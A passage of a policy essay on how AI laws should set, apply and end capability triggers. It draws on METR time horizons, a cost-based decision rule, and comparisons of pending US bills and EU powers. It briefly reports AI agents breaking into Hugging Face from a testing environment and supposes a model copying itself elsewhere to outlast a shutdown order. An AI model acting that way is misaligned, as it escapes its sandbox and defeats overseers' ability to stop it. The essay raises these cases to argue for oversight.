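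The right measure depends on which risk a legislature is worried about. METR's tasks have checkable results, so they are a reasonable guide to hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. They are a worse guide to whether AI can run a research programme, because a bad choice of direction may take a year to show. Even on checkable tasks, a 32-fold longer time horizon does not mean 32 times as much ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius, so nobody can say whether going from 1 hour to 32 is a bigger gain in ability than going from 27 hours to 864.

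### How early the trigger has to be

If a rule takes time to take effect, its trigger has to be met at least that long before the danger arises. Suppose, for example, that Congress wanted protections in force before a model could do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. On METR's trend, the horizon would grow about 32-fold during an 18-month wait, so the trigger would have to be set at about 62 hours (2,000 ÷ 32), which public models would reach in a little over four months. With a 90-day wait, the trigger could be as high as 1,100 hours.

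Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets a 90-day deadline for the testing programme. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the bill would also require a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days, so Congress would receive it after about three more doublings. A short deadline does not guarantee a working programme, because an agency has to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they examine and write rules that survive a lawsuit.

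Any wait begins only after Congress has passed the law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The early steps can go faster. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, turned a discussion draft into a formal bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. But even if the SAFE AI Act became law on January 1, 2027, which nobody expects, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind forecasts that minimal AGI will more likely than not have arrived by then.

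The draft offers a partial remedy by giving the Commerce Secretary the power, almost immediately, to issue emergency orders halting a dangerous model. But the measures that are supposed to supply the evidence for using that power would take effect many months later. Until then, officials would depend on what companies chose to show them, on whistleblowers, and on accidents too large to hide. Reporting duties need much less preparation than safety standards, and I see no good reason why they should wait as long.

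### How sure must the decider be?

Nobody will be certain that AI has entered a dangerous phase, so the decider needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let p be the probability that the phase has begun, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the cost of a miss. If a regulator acts, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If it waits, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when:

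p > C / (C + L)

If a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability that the phase has begun exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If a miss would be twice as bad, it should wait until the probability exceeds one third. A regulator who put that probability at 10% would therefore act in the first case and wait in the second, on the same evidence.

L here is the whole harm H minus the cost of acting C, so the rule gives the same answer as simply comparing p with C/H.

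For a measure with a long waiting period, p should be the probability that the phase will have begun by the time the measure takes effect. A regulator might estimate a 3% probability that the phase has already begun and a 40% probability that it will have begun 18 months from now. Under either value of L, the 40% estimate would justify starting the waiting period, even though the 3% estimate would not justify an emergency order.

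The formula treats each decision in isolation. A regulator who acts at 4.8% will be wrong 20 times out of 21, and companies that have been through several false alarms may put little effort into complying the next time the trigger is met. Frequent reviews make false alarms more likely. If each quarterly review has a 10% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one in three years is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²).

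The formula also adds up costs regardless of who pays them. Suppose a false alarm costs a developer $1 billion, while a miss costs society $20 billion, of which the developer pays only $1 billion. The developer's threshold is then 50%, while society's is 4.8%. An honest developer with excellent information would still act much too late if it counted only its own losses. Strict liability for accidents would bring the two thresholds closer, though no company could pay for the worst accidents.

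People also disagree about L. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The two could have accepted the same formula and still reached opposite decisions by using different numbers. For someone who counts human extinction as a possible loss, L may be thousands of times C, and almost any probability is then high enough. This is a reason to use the formula to choose among measures of different cost, and to be wary of it when one enormous number determines the result.

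Finally, acting may not work. If a measure would prevent only a quarter of the loss, L in the formula is divided by four, and a 20-to-1 ratio gives a threshold of 17% instead of 4.8%. An emergency order to switch off a model that has already copied itself elsewhere might prevent even less.

### Choosing the decider

Someone has to estimate p, and the people with the best information have the most to lose from a high estimate. The table compares six possible deciders. Its entries are rough judgements, and a good law could improve several of them.

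| Decider | Access to evidence | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete for its own models, none for rivals' | High | Low | Days |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer or the law allows | High, but few staff | Good, unless the developer chooses and pays it | Days to months |
| Expert panel | What others hand over | High | Depends on who appoints it | Weeks to months |
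| Regulator | Whatever the law compels | Moderate, depends on funding | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Days to months |
| Legislature | Hearings and subpoenas | Low | Answers to voters, open to lobbying | Months to years |
| International body | What member states grant | Can borrow experts | Good towards companies, weak towards powerful states | Months to years |

A legislature is too slow to decide that a trigger has been met, but it has the best claim to set C and L, because weighing a lost medical advance against a small chance of disaster is a political question. Engineers at a laboratory have no special authority on that question, though they know best whether a model can carry out an attack. A sensible law would have elected members fix the condition and the consequence in advance, people with access to the model test it against the condition, and an official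 apply the rule by a deadline.

Outside evaluators have the skill but often lack staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, some models are not measured until a while after their release and others may never be. That is acceptable for a research group, but a law could not depend on measurements that might come late or not at all. An expert panel can supply judgement that a small agency lacks, though the panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract never had to give a verdict.

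Of the deciders in the table, only an international body could apply one standard to American and Chinese laboratories, but it would need inspection rights that neither country has granted. Until they do, it could compile reports from national regulators, much as the WHO can describe a pandemic but cannot order countries to act.

### Three bills before Congress

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Besides the SAFE AI Act, they are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues compare them, and their main differences are these:

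| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | The model meets government safety standards | The government approves the model | No binding federal standard, but the government can block |

None of the three, as described, requires an official to declare that AGI is near. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a phase trigger. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It could limit growth without proving that AI had caused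 it, which would avoid the hardest part of a trigger based on AI R&D acceleration. But CAISI would still have to choose a measure of capability and decide how much growth is too much.

The bills differ on who should do the testing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers on the grounds that adequate tests don't exist yet and that a paying market would draw talent and money to the science of building them. Evaluators such as METR now depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests instead that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch.

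I find the second argument more persuasive for deciding whether to block a model, and the first more persuasive for research into new tests. Five companies are too few customers to support real competition among verifiers, and each would be very valuable to the verifier it hired. Under the draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in the autumn, laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out a crude bribe, but an evaluator that finds an imminent danger may still not get next year's contract. The regulator could prevent this by charging the companies a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

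Government testing has its own weaknesses. A president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary who blocks a favoured company's model, and the department's usual job is to promote American business. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the department would have to ask a court to block a release, so a judge would make the final decision (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). This protects companies from political favouritism. But the department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from one of three listed causes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. A better compromise would let an official halt a model for a few weeks and require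 a judge's approval to extend the halt.

A law must also specify what happens if the decider runs out of time. One proposal for a mandatory federal test would let developers go ahead once a deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology, which reviewed the proposal, observes that such a test binds developers only as far as the testing centre's capacity allows. Under an approval system like MONITOR's, developers must wait for a decision, so a short-staffed agency would delay harmless models instead of letting dangerous ones through. Which default is better again depends on C and L. If a model does well on a cheap screening test for weapons or hacking capabilities, the default should be to wait.

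### Voluntary review in America, late review in Europe

The United States already reviews models before release under a June 2026 executive order, but participation is voluntary. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman told reporters that the government had requested no changes. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the framework expressly disclaims any power of preclearance. Refusing might still hurt a company that wants government contracts, and Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR in effect formalises the administration's current approach. The SI Force, a White House body, has since increased the pressure by giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

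A voluntary review can begin quickly because it needs no statute, and officials can learn how to test while Congress debates one. But it fails in the most important case, when a company disagrees with the reviewers and a rival is about to launch.

The European Commission has power that American reviewers lack. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about eleven days of sales, so a rich company might risk the fine, but losing the European market would hurt it far more. But Constantin notes that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, by which point customers have it and, if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall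 it.

### Ways around a trigger

A developer can avoid any rule that begins at release by not releasing the model. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Even if their motive is caution, a company that uses its best model only to build the next one escapes every test that customers or regulators would run at launch. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

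In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators to require examination of models before internal deployment as well as before release (ARI, 2026), which the SAFE AI Act would do. This would still leave a gap, because models can cause harm before they are deployed, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment. July's version of the FRONTIER Act is broader, defining catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

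Withholding evidence can prevent any trigger that requires proof from being met. Anthropic's redactions kept most of METR's best evidence from the public for a reason unrelated to evading a law, but a company trying to evade one could give the same reason. A regulator can demand to see trade secrets in private, but it is harder to demand the results of a test that nobody ran, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. Whistleblower protections would help uncover results that a company has hidden.

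A company can also dispute what the words mean. Anthropic and Cotra have already read Anthropic's acceleration threshold differently in good faith. With billions of dollars at stake, lawyers would find many more disagreements, and they could litigate a word such as "imminent" in a statute for a long time. If a lawsuit took six months and the court suspended the rule in the meantime, time horizons would roughly triple on METR's trend before anyone had to comply. Duties to report and to keep logs should therefore stay in force during an appeal, because complying with them does little damage even if the trigger turns out not to have been met.

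### Ending the rule

An expiry date is the simplest way to stop a mistaken rule from lasting forever, but it ends the rule whether or not the danger has passed. Since 2007 the Department of Homeland Security had inspected chemical plants that terrorists might use, under a programme that Congress had to keep renewing. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. Inspectors lost their legal power over more than 3,000 high-risk sites, although nobody had found that the plants had become safer.

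Renewal can also become routine. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a presidential emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. The act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's consent. After the Supreme Court ruled against that kind of legislative veto in 1983, Congress had to change the law so that the president can veto a resolution to end an emergency. The president, who declares the emergency, therefore also has most of the power over when it ends.

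An official who has declared that AI has entered a regulated phase would have reasons to keep the restrictions in place. If the official lifts them and a disaster follows, everybody will know whose decision it was, but few people will notice if needless restrictions delay new medicines. This is an argument for review by people who played no part in the original finding, such as a separate panel, and for requiring the regulator to publish new evidence each time it wants an extension.

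The length of the term matters too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the House draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. On METR's trend, that is enough time for ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judges it harmful on balance because of that clause. A temporary ban on stricter rules, like a temporary restriction on developers, can outlast the conditions that made it look reasonable. The December bills leave stronger state laws in place, so some protection would remain if a federal rule expired by accident.

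A duty tied to the pace of progress can end when progress slows, but the threshold for ending it should be lower than the threshold for starting it. If extra inspections began when a developer's rate of progress reached twice the baseline, they might end only after the rate had stayed below 1.5 times the baseline for a year. With a single threshold at twice the baseline, the inspections could stop and start with every new set of benchmark scores.

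The formula for starting a rule also applies to keeping it. At each review, C is the cost of another term and L is the loss if the regulator lifts the rule too soon. Developers who want a rule to end have a reason to produce evidence, even though they had a reason to hide it when the rule was about to begin. A law can use this by letting them apply for early release if they open their models, logs and internal test results to the reviewers.
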